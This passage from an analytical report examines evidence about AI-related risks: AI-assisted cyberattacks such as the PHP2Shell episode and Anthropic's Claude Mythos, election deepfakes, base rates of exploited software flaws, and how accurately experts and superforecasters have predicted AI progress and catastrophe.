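The 80–90% figure measures how much of the work the hackers handed to Claude, not the uplift it gave them. Nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations the same group would have got into without Claude. It might have breached as many with more staff, or it might have had time for only five targets. The case showed that a capable group could hand most of an intrusion to an AI agent and sometimes succeed, which some people had doubted. Murray had not, because hacking involves many of the same tasks as ordinary programming.

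### Claude Mythos and the month after

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and gave access only to selected companies, so that they could test their defences. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in tests, without human direction, the model found unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and wrote exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in. Its success rate at developing working exploits was 72.4%. Governments called in their banks to discuss the danger, and by early May the White House was considering rules on how companies release new models.

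Sceptics objected to the conditions of the tests. The writer Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, draws on a collection of criticisms by Gary Marcus. One researcher had noticed that Mythos's much-publicised attack on the Firefox browser worked only with some common security features switched off. Newport adds that an earlier Claude model had already found over 500 serious flaws, and that Mythos improved on that model's score on a standard cybersecurity benchmark only from 66.6% to 83.1%. He calls this solid incremental progress. The failure rate also roughly halved, from 33.4% to 16.9%, but a bank can't work out from either description how many more break-ins to expect.

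The objection that attracted most attention was that much cheaper models could do the same. The security company AISLE tested eight of them on a decades-old flaw that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos, and all eight spotted it. But AISLE had given each model the faulty piece of code, often with a hint about what to look for, while Mythos had searched whole programs. AISLE acknowledged that its results were an upper bound on what the models would manage alone. Judging the cheap models properly would also require knowing how often they report flaws in code that has none.

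Newport lists AISLE's experiment and a similar finding from the head of Hugging Face as separate evidence. A reader pointed out in the comments that the head of Hugging Face had been quoting AISLE, so the sceptics had counted one experiment twice. This is an easy mistake when a result spreads through social media.

By 20 May, the fears were "looking overstated", according to Reuters' *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026). Practitioners told the agency that for months, if not years, AI had been finding more flaws than they could handle, and that the hard part was checking the flaws and fixing them without breaking anything. A former FBI official said that ransomware gangs, who lock victims' files and demand payment, were already completing attacks in under an hour and that most threats still did not use AI.

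These are good reasons to doubt that Mythos would transform hacking overnight. The quiet month is a poor reason, because criminals had no general access to Mythos and there was almost no exposure to the threat. The backlog of unfixed flaws is only partly reassuring, since defenders have to deal with every serious flaw to stop an attacker who may need only one.

On 11 May, nine days before the Reuters article, Google announced the first known case of a major cybercrime group using AI to discover an unknown software flaw. The group was planning to exploit the flaw against many targets at once. The announcement undermines any claim that only laboratories could do this, but it doesn't conflict with the practitioners' main point, which was about how often such attacks would happen and how much they would add to existing crime.

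CSIS also thinks that the ordinary uses of AI matter more for now. In its most telling example, one capable operator breached nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, using Claude Code and ChatGPT to examine hundreds of servers and refine attacks much faster than a person could alone. The operator still directed every stage. CSIS believes AI helps moderately skilled groups most, because they know enough to correct its mistakes but used to lack the staff for large operations. Anthropic noticed something similar in its biology tests, where users who could challenge the model caught more of its errors.

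### The PHP alarm of October 2026

PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for flaws that could let an attacker take over a server without a password. Researchers had found the flaws with the help of AI and named them PHP2Shell. Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues (2026) warned in *PHP2Shell*, the security company Wiz's announcement, that every affected website was at immediate risk and that some attacks would be fairly easy.

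News of the flaws had leaked. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the fix, and that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands in the two hours after it, and millions by early Thursday. Japanese banks and airlines took services offline. But officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had not seen any attempt succeed, according to Constantin (2026) in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. The vice-president of the BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, said it had expected the attackers to be much faster.

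The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) carried a report that attackers had used the flaws to reach passwords at a European government body. Palo Alto Networks had linked the breach to the flaws on 23 October but withdrew that claim two days later because it could not confirm how the attackers had got in.

In SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs separates three things that reports of "exploitation" tended to combine: many attempts, an attack that works on a particular server, and a mass attack that works on many kinds of server. By 26 October there was plenty of evidence of attempts and good evidence that an attack could work, but no evidence of a mass attack. One group in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from 70 countries. Adel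 Karimi of the AI company Perplexity had recorded 35 successes against his decoys, though he stressed that he had set them up to make success easy.

That afternoon SC Media UK knew of no public report of a successful attack on a real organisation, but by then attackers had probably broken into two dozen firewalls, the devices that protect the entrance to a network. The security company Dream reconstructed the case from files the attackers had left behind and published it the same day in *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026). Most of the break-ins took place on 23 and 24 October. For two or three days, it was accurate to say there were "no known attacks", even though attacks had already happened.

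Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, describes a narrow campaign. The attackers started with about 19,000 internet-visible firewalls and cut the list to 240 in four countries. They broke into 24 (a report by the company Dream gives 25 servers) and pursued only two, which belonged to an organisation linked to the US government. Dream blames a Chinese group and found signs that the attackers used AI tools, including Claude Code, but finding a program installed doesn't show how much it contributed. The US cybersecurity agency declined to comment on the report. Another company, GreyNoise, had counted at least six successful uses of the flaws by 29 October.

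Six weeks after the fix, the trade press had not settled whether the alarm was justified. On 3 December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether "Black October" had been an emergency or an overreaction.

### Did quick patching prevent a disaster?

Many organisations acted fast. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), a running collection of reports, records that the hosting company DreamHost had updated its whole network by 22 October. If the fixes prevented a mass attack, the warning worked but looks like a false alarm, as some people believe happened with the Year 2000 repairs.

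The timing counts against this as the main explanation. Attackers made millions of attempts within a day of the announcement, when many servers must still have been unpatched, and officials knew of no success. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* also notes that PHP's maintainers issued no official fix for versions 8.1 and older, so the owners of servers running those versions could not simply install an update. If only patching had held the attackers back, they should have taken over those older servers in large numbers, but nobody had reported that by the end of October. The test is imperfect because the owners of neglected servers are also the least likely to notice a break-in.

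A better explanation is that the attacks were hard to carry out on ordinary websites. In *I want my Wednesday back*, the developer Lucas Luitjes (2026) examined the best public exploit he could find and concluded that it suited a server with little traffic whose exact software the attacker already knew. On a busy site, the attack would take days and be easy to notice. He agreed that the flaws were critical and that people should install the fix quickly, but objected to security vendors telling everyone to do so within minutes.

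The security analyst Adrian Sanabria wrote in late October that none of the public exploits seemed to work, and that two companies with working ones had not released them. "We lucked out," he wrote, adding "so far" in capitals. Trail of Bits, one of the two companies, described its exploit as effective against ordinary servers under normal load. If that is right, skilled people could build a working attack within a week or so, and patching mattered most for the weeks that followed.

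So the warning was right about the flaws but wrong about how quickly and easily they could be attacked. Someone who acted on it lost a working day and removed a real weakness. A bank that shut down its services lost more and probably gained little during that first day, though nobody could have known this on the Wednesday morning.

### What millions of failures are worth

Zero known successes in millions of attempts is weaker evidence of safety than the count suggests, because most of the attempts came from people running a small number of faulty programs over and over. If a million attempts had been independent trials with the same chance of success, the rule of three would put that chance below three in a million. But rerunning a program that cannot work doesn't show whether a working one would succeed. Luitjes cites an operator of decoy servers that, two days after the announcement, had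 not seen a single attempt capable of succeeding, so none of the attempts it had seen was a fair test of the flaws.

The attackers in Dream's report wrote their own exploit for one make of firewall and got into 24 of the 240 devices on their list, or 10%. The average success rate across all attempts by all attackers would have been close to zero, and the owner of one of those firewalls would have learned nothing useful from it.

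OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) covers the first 48 hours on a network of decoys. OffSeq says the decoys logged what attackers sent but did not run it. They could not have recorded a success even if the attack worked, so a clean record from them is no evidence of safety. Karimi's decoys had the opposite bias, since he had made them unusually easy to break into. Together, the two sets of decoys show that people were trying the attack and that it was possible, but not how often it succeeded on real websites. *PHP2Shell* (Shriki, Dorfman and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by Wiz, comes closer because it also covers real systems. By 27 October, Wiz had seen few attempts and no successes, but some of its partners had privately shown it exploits that worked on a variety of targets.

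### How often a known flaw leads to an attack

Software flaws are one of the few threats for which analysts can count how many known weaknesses attackers actually use. Researchers give each published flaw a number in a public list, and security companies watch for attacks that use it. A 2024 study by the Cyentia Institute and FIRST, an association of security teams, found signs of exploitation for about 6% of all published flaws. An earlier study by Jay Jacobs and colleagues found about 5.5% for flaws published between 2009 and 2018.

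The US government's catalogue of exploited flaws gives a much lower figure, about 0.5%. At the end of 2025 it listed roughly 1,500 of some 300,000 published flaws. The gap comes mostly from different definitions of exploitation. The government adds a flaw only when it has reliable evidence of an attack and users can do something about the flaw. The 6% comes largely from sensors that detect attempts, whether or not they succeed.

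| Measure | Share of published flaws | What it can miss or overstate |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of exploitation, 2024 study | about 6% | Counts failed attempts, misses attacks that no sensor recognises |
| US government catalogue, end of 2025 | about 0.5% | Leaves out attacks without firm evidence or without a remedy |

Both figures are also too low in some respects. A sensor can recognise an attack only after somebody has described it, and companies write such descriptions mainly for popular products, so an attack on an obscure accounting program may never be detected. Recently published flaws have also had less time to attract attackers, so the share of them used in attacks will rise.

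Neither figure would have been a good forecast for PHP2Shell. Most published flaws affect software that few people use, or are useful only to someone who is already inside the system. PHP2Shell belongs to a much smaller class of flaws that need no password and affect most of the web, and these are far more likely to be attacked. It is nearly always safe to predict that someone will use such a flaw, and attackers used PHP2Shell within days.

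The counts also include every exploited flaw equally, however much harm it did, so the base rate they give for being attacked cannot be used as a base rate for disaster. PHP2Shell entered the government's catalogue in the last week of October, where it has the same status as flaws that criminals have used against thousands of companies.

AI may lower the percentage of published flaws that attackers use even as the number they use rises, so the percentage alone could make the danger seem to be shrinking. Suppose researchers publish 40,000 flaws in a year and attackers use 6% of them, or 2,400. If AI helps researchers find 100,000 flaws and attackers use 3%, the percentage halves, but the number used rises to 3,000.

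### Election deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording, made with AI, of something that did not happen. More than half the world's population lived in countries that held national elections in 2024, and many people expected deepfakes to disrupt them. That January, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Within days, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a copy of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary.

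The counts made afterwards were much lower than people had feared. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute identified 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral around the British, French and European Parliament elections of 2024. Meta reported that AI-generated material made up less than 1% of the election and political misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists then at Princeton, examined 78 cases that the magazine *Wired* had collected from around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them, such as when a campaign used AI to translate a speech. They judged that people could have produced most of the deceptive content cheaply without AI.

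That last finding is about marginal risk. A campaign can make its opponent look drunk without AI by slowing down a genuine video. People who already distrust the opponent may believe a crude fake as readily as a good one. If the supply of lies never limited their influence, making lies easier to produce would change little.

But the counts include only the fakes that researchers noticed, and fakes were hardest to notice in private chats and in small local contests, where one recording might matter most. The counts also don't measure how fakes affected votes. A fake that a million people saw may have changed no one's mind, while one that reached 5,000 people in a close council race could have decided it. To measure a fake's effect, researchers would have to know how the people who saw it would have voted otherwise. The evidence from 2024 is strong enough to reject the prediction that deepfakes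 would overwhelm national elections that year, but it doesn't show that they had no effect anywhere.

In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news broadcast showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. People had warned about well-timed forgeries like this one. She won with about 63% of the vote, so the fake did not decide the result. But with a margin that wide, it could have reduced her share by several percentage points without anyone being able to tell.

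The counts from 2024 reflect the tools and habits of that year, so they are weak grounds for confidence about the US midterms of November 2026, by which time anyone could make convincing video with sound in minutes. A fair comparison would need the same definition of a deepfake and the same amount of searching in both years. Otherwise, better detection or a larger team of researchers could alone explain a rise in cases.

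### How to read a first incident

First reports rarely come from neutral observers. Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that its model was powerful and its monitoring good. Security companies sell more when customers are frightened, while victims often prefer to stay silent. Newport would discount AI companies' claims almost entirely until somebody verifies them. That goes too far when the company holds the only logs, but readers can reasonably ask whether it would have made the same announcement about a minor incident. If so, the announcement is weak evidence that the incident was serious.

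How an incident was discovered also affects what it can show about undiscovered ones. VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* describes one operator who ran 66 AI-driven operations in sixteen days and reached 48 systems. The company found out because the operator had left a server open to the internet. Dream also worked from files that attackers had failed to protect. Hackers who leave no such material exposed are missing from this record, and they are probably more skilled. Anthropic can monitor how people use Claude, but nobody can do the same for a group that runs a downloaded model on its own computers.

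On 22 of the 24 firewalls in Dream's case, the attackers had done nothing except install a way to get back in, so an owner who looked only for stolen data or damage would have found neither.

Changes in detection can also look like changes in the threat. Suppose hackers carry out 20 AI-run intrusions every year, and investigators discover 5% of them in the first year and 25% in the second. Reports would rise from one to five even though the hackers' activity hadn't changed. CrowdStrike, a security company, reported that attacks by "AI-enabled" adversaries rose by 89% from 2024 to 2025. That number would rise if the same gangs carried out the same attacks but started using chatbots to write their emails. The malware library Malpedia links Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 to 37 tracked groups, compared with one for the 2025 espionage report. This is evidence that misuse was no longer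 an isolated oddity, but it doesn't show a 37-fold increase, because the two reports differ in scope.

One incident proves that something can happen but is weak evidence of how often it happens. If incidents occur independently at a steady rate and investigators see exactly one in a year, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about one every 40 years to between five and six a year. The right conclusion also depends a good deal on what a person believed before. In November 2025, people who believed that AI agents could not carry out most of an intrusion had to give up that belief, while people who already expected such attacks several times a year learned almost nothing.

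The time before the first incident narrows the range. If one of the first six months has an incident, Laplace's rule gives an estimate of 2/8, or 25% a month. If the first incident comes after ten years in which people had the means and the motive, the estimate is 2/122, or 1.6%. The November 2025 case came within months of the release of agents that could do this kind of work, which is a reason to expect a high rate. But analysts studied this technique closely because it had produced an incident, and gave less attention to others that became possible at the same time and led to nothing. A rate based only on techniques that made the news will therefore be too high.

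A near miss can support opposite conclusions. Google caught a criminal group preparing a mass attack, which shows both that criminals had the ability and that defenders stopped them. NASA's managers chose the reassuring interpretation of the Shuttle's damaged seals. It helps to ask what prevented the harm and whether it would do so again. Google might catch the next group too, or that group might be more careful. With PHP2Shell, the main barrier in the first days was that nobody had published a reliable attack. Once somebody does, that barrier is gone for good and only servers with the fix are safe.

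## Forecasts by experts and by skilled generalists

Forecasting next year's attacks takes judgement, however well an analyst understands last month's, so a government that wants a numerical forecast has to ask people for probabilities. It can ask specialists in the danger or **superforecasters**, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range probability forecasts. The two groups have given very different answers about AI.

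### How to score a forecast

Nobody can score a forecast unless the question defines in advance what counts as a yes. "Will an AI system reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025?" meets this requirement, but "Will AI become dangerous?" is too vague. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that people therefore prove their skill on clearly defined questions and then have to use it on less clearly defined ones.

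The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the **Brier score**, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose someone gives a 70% chance that a government will block the release of an AI model this year. If that happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it doesn't, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Lower scores are better, and a person who always answers 50% gets 0.25 on every question. Organisers average the scores over many questions to reduce the effect of luck.

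If an event has a real probability p and a forecaster reports q, the score to expect is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p), which comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. The other part, (q − p)², is the penalty for a wrong probability. It is zero only when q equals p, so people get the best expected score by reporting what they believe.

From 2011 the American intelligence research agency IARPA ran a four-year forecasting contest on geopolitical and economic questions. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers won it by finding the most accurate 2% of their volunteers and putting them in teams, as *Asking Better Questions* (2023) recounts. The contest showed that some people are reliably better than others at forecasting events a year or so away, but it did not test them on catastrophes.

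### Why rare events defeat the score

The expected penalty, (q − p)², is close to zero when the forecast and the real probability are both small. A forecast of 1% when the real probability is 0.1% is wrong by a factor of ten, but its expected penalty is only 0.00008, compared with 0.01 for a forecast of 60% when the real probability is 50%.

Luck also makes it hard to tell whether 1% or 0.1% was the better forecast. If 300 independent events each have a 1% chance, there is about a 5% chance that none happens (0.99³⁰⁰). If each has a 0.1% chance, that rises to about 74% (0.999³⁰⁰). Seeing none of the 300 happen would therefore favour the lower figure by about 15 to 1. That is decent evidence, but no organiser has 300 independent catastrophes to ask about. With 30 events at a true 1% each, there is again a 74% chance that none happens. In that case, the forecaster who correctly said 1% would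 score worse than one who said 0.1%, and one who said zero for every event would score best.

### The Persuasion Tournament

Tetlock is president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other subjects. They made forecasts for dates from 2024 to 2100. Over four stages, they wrote down their reasons and revised their forecasts in teams. They could win prizes for persuasive reasoning as well as for accuracy.

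To award the prizes without waiting until 2100, the organisers used **reciprocal scoring** for dates after 2030. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest scored best. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Institute, gives the median forecasts on AI. Catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left.

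| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. The superforecasters expected advanced AI to arrive later, but this explains only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants had to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who replied raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was still six times as high, so the groups also disagreed about what such AI would do. Doubters in the teams argued, as Marcus would in 2026, that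 killing everyone is very hard in practice, and they mentioned the millions of people who live in remote places.

Waiting will not settle the argument either, unless a catastrophe occurs. The superforecasters gave a 99.99% chance that there would be no AI catastrophe by 2030, and the experts gave 99.65%. If none occurs by then, the odds that the superforecasters rather than the experts are right will rise by only about a third of one per cent. If none occurs by 2100, those odds will have risen by only 11%.

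### Four months of argument

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other, even though participants had money at stake and months to persuade each other. They think this would be odd if people had been weighing the evidence impartially, but less odd if people look for support for what they already believe, and do so more freely when no result will embarrass them in their lifetime. The forecasts of the participants most worried about AI support this explanation, because they were extreme for the distant future but not for the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

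In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, some participants gave more ordinary reasons for the failure to agree. They had been arguing in writing with a dozen mostly anonymous team-mates. One recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the original reasoning and had only the notes. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The tournament is therefore good evidence that this kind of exchange does not lead people to agree, but weaker evidence that nothing could.

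The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who already considered the subject important were more likely to spend months of their spare time on it, so the experts' median estimate may be well above that of AI researchers in general.

Those who did best at reciprocal scoring gave lower estimates of risk, but Hadshar gives a good reason to hesitate before counting this as evidence in the superforecasters' favor. Superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, whom many of them knew and had talked to for years. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. The top fifth of experts on the AI questions consisted of only five people.

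### What had come true by 2025

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave in 2022 to the outcomes that occurred.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
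| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected climate technology to advance faster than it did, the opposite of their mistake about AI. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Across all the questions,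 the two groups were about equally accurate.

Experts and skilled generalists both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the trend will continue". Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, and predicting no change scores very well on such questions. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

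The Institute had hoped to learn whether more accurate forecasters were more or less worried about the long run, but it found no link. The correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Neither the worried participants nor the calm ones can therefore cite better short-range accuracy to support their views.

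Accuracy about AI should perhaps count for more than accuracy about hydrogen when judging AI risk, and the experts were more accurate about AI. But the four AI results all followed from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are not independent successes. Predicting how fast a technology will improve is also different from predicting whether it will kill people.

Experts and superforecasters also greatly underestimated AI's performance on the same MATH test in an earlier contest, which ran from 2021 to 2023, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found the same pattern in more recent forecasts, including some of his own. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the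 end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, the most famous in mathematics, in about 2054. An OpenAI model solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

### Forecasts of an AI-assisted epidemic

In a 2025 study of biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for **conditional forecasts**, probabilities that hold only if something else happens first. The forecasts were about an epidemic in 2028 that people cause, by accident or on purpose, and that kills more than 100,000. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert gave this a 0.3% chance, rising to 1.5% if AI could match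 a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Over ten years, 0.3% a year adds up to a chance of about 3%, and 1.5% a year to about 14%.

Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey.

A later survey suggests that the experts' real estimate had not become 1.5%. Some months after o3 had passed the mark, the Institute asked 77 people, again a mixture of experts and superforecasters, about a slightly broader event, an outbreak in 2028 with 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%. These were different respondents, and some may not have heard of o3's result. But a test score can also seem more ominous as a distant possibility than it does once a model has reached it and life has gone on as before. People who make a conditional forecast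 may therefore change their minds about what a result means once it comes.

The median expert in the study put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell back to 0.4% if two protective measures were also in place: AI companies guarded their models against people who try to get round the safeguards, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. No experiment supports the 0.4%, and the condition is severe, so the figure mainly shows that the experts considered AI only one of several things an attacker would need.

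### Predicting the laboratory trial

The later survey had another purpose. Its participants predicted the result of Active Site's trial, in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without AI, before the results were known. For once the answer was only a few months away. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give the median predictions for the share of novices who would finish all three core tasks:

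| | Internet alone | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The superforecasters came closest and the virologists were furthest away. The groups were so small that their medians are unstable, and none of the comparisons between groups that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant. But when they resampled the data, the groups stayed in the same order more than three-quarters of the time.

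The virologists' largest mistake was expecting 30% of novices to succeed with the internet alone, more than four times the real figure. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard the work was to learn. Their two median forecasts imply that AI multiplies the success rate by about 1.3, while the superforecasters' medians imply that AI doubles it. Hong and colleagues later estimated a factor of 1.4 from all five tasks together. The superforecasters were better at predicting how many novices would succeed, but the virologists may have been as good or better at predicting how much AI would help.

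The trial cannot settle that separate question, because only nine people finished the core tasks. The medians for all 77 forecasters imply a factor of 2.25, which lies inside the trial's 95% interval. The trial does rule out the number of successes they expected. At a rate of 27%, about 21 people in the AI group would have succeeded, but only four did.

After seeing the results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That is a sensible change after one trial of a few tasks. They also considered a hypothetical repeat in which 25% of the AI group succeeded in the laboratory, five times the internet group's 5%. Their median estimate for that case was 0.7%, roughly double the 0.3% they gave before seeing the results.

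The forecasters may also have learnt too much from the result when they predicted the outcome of a real repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. Their median prediction was a success rate of 7%, and half of the predictions were between 6% and 7.5%. Rodriguez and colleagues have since found that models from 2026 no longer give the bad advice about materials that spoiled many attempts at assembling DNA. If that advice was an important obstacle, 7% could turn out to be too low, even though the forecasters had previously overestimated AI.

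### Test scores and practical effects

In these studies, the same kinds of people underestimated how well AI would do on tests and overestimated how useful it would be in a laboratory. These errors are compatible, because developers can train models on the sort of problems that tests contain. Progress can also look slower than it is. Todd admits that he used to read a rise from 2% to 4% as a small gain, although on the curve that scores tend to follow, it is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

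Practical work can fail even when the advice is good. Anyone who has read about a model's test scores can easily imagine it giving good advice, but imagining all the places where the work would still go wrong takes more effort.

This is a plausible account of one trial, but it may not hold for forecasters in general. Forecasters have also been too cautious about some practical matters. Superforecasters expected the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was $100 billion by July. But most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and Todd agrees that it has had none. For a threat that depends on what people do with AI, it makes sense to ask separately when a model will have an ability and how much effect that ability will have, without assuming that someone who is good at one question is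 good at the other.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The experts in a study published in June 2026 seem far more worried than those in the tournament. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the **Delphi method**, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. If governments and companies carried on as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. The AI experts in the tournament had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%, about a sixtieth of that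 figure.

Most of the difference probably comes from how each study defined a catastrophe. In the tournament, a catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people. The Delphi study also counted events that caused a million deaths, a financial loss above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. The financial threshold was $10 billion during testing, but Saeri and colleagues raised it because some of the risks already caused more damage than that every year.

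In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the same panel of experts and superforecasters gave very different probabilities for an AI disaster by 2050 depending on how the disaster was defined. For an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, the median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. For one that kills more than 10% of humanity, the median expert said 2%.

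The panel also helps explain the Delphi result. Its experts thought that if the smaller kind of disaster happened, there was a one in four chance that it would come by 2031. A quarter of 62% is about 16%, which is similar to the Delphi study's figures for its worst risks. Both surveys use the same financial threshold. So the Delphi experts may have been thinking mainly of expensive disasters, about which other forecasters largely agree with them, and their answers are a poor guide to how likely they considered a disaster with 800 million deaths.

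Saeri and colleagues also report means, while the tournament and the panel report medians. If nine experts say 2% and a tenth says 90%, the median is 2% and the mean is almost 11%. The choice matters most when a few people are very worried, which is common with AI. The sample probably leaned towards worried people too. Of 826 people the team invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey. Others volunteered, and each expert rated only the risks in their own field.

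Eighteen risks of 10% each do not make disaster nearly certain. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but could be as low as 10% if they all described the same few scenarios. The categories overlap considerably. For example, an AI-assisted biological attack would fit under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their figures as a high total.

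Writers who cite a forecast also sometimes leave out which group made it. Saeri and colleagues write in their introduction that the tournament's forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. That was the median forecast of the 29 AI experts who answered the question. The median for the 88 superforecasters was 0.38%.

The format of the answer can greatly affect a forecast. Alongside the tournament, the Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median for extinction by AI before 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, they read examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then completed the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, lower by a factor of 600,000. People who are asked for a percentage tend to choose a whole number, and the smallest one above zero is 1%. An employee of the Institute expected the effect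 to be weaker among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or had settled views, but nobody had tested that. If the effect were even a thousandth as strong among experts, it would still change their estimates by a factor of several hundred.

### Accuracy over decades

There is almost no evidence about whether anyone can forecast such risks decades ahead. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) looked for some to decide whether to believe the tournament's experts or its superforecasters about biological catastrophe. It found a study of the effects of development programmes several years out, in which superforecasters were better than academics at giving a range that contained the answer, and a project by Gary Ackerman that had asked specialists to forecast biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. It called the evidence scant but preferred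 the superforecasters, partly because of this evidence and partly for other reasons, including their success at reciprocal scoring. That success may show only that they knew each other, and the equal accuracy of the two groups in 2025 has further weakened the case for preferring them.

The tournament's next answers are due in 2030 and will allow the first comparison of forecasts made eight years ahead. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about machine intelligence for decades, will have declared by then that AI with general human-level ability exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If it happens, the experts will deserve more trust about the pace of AI, but the result will be only indirect evidence about whether such AI is deadly.

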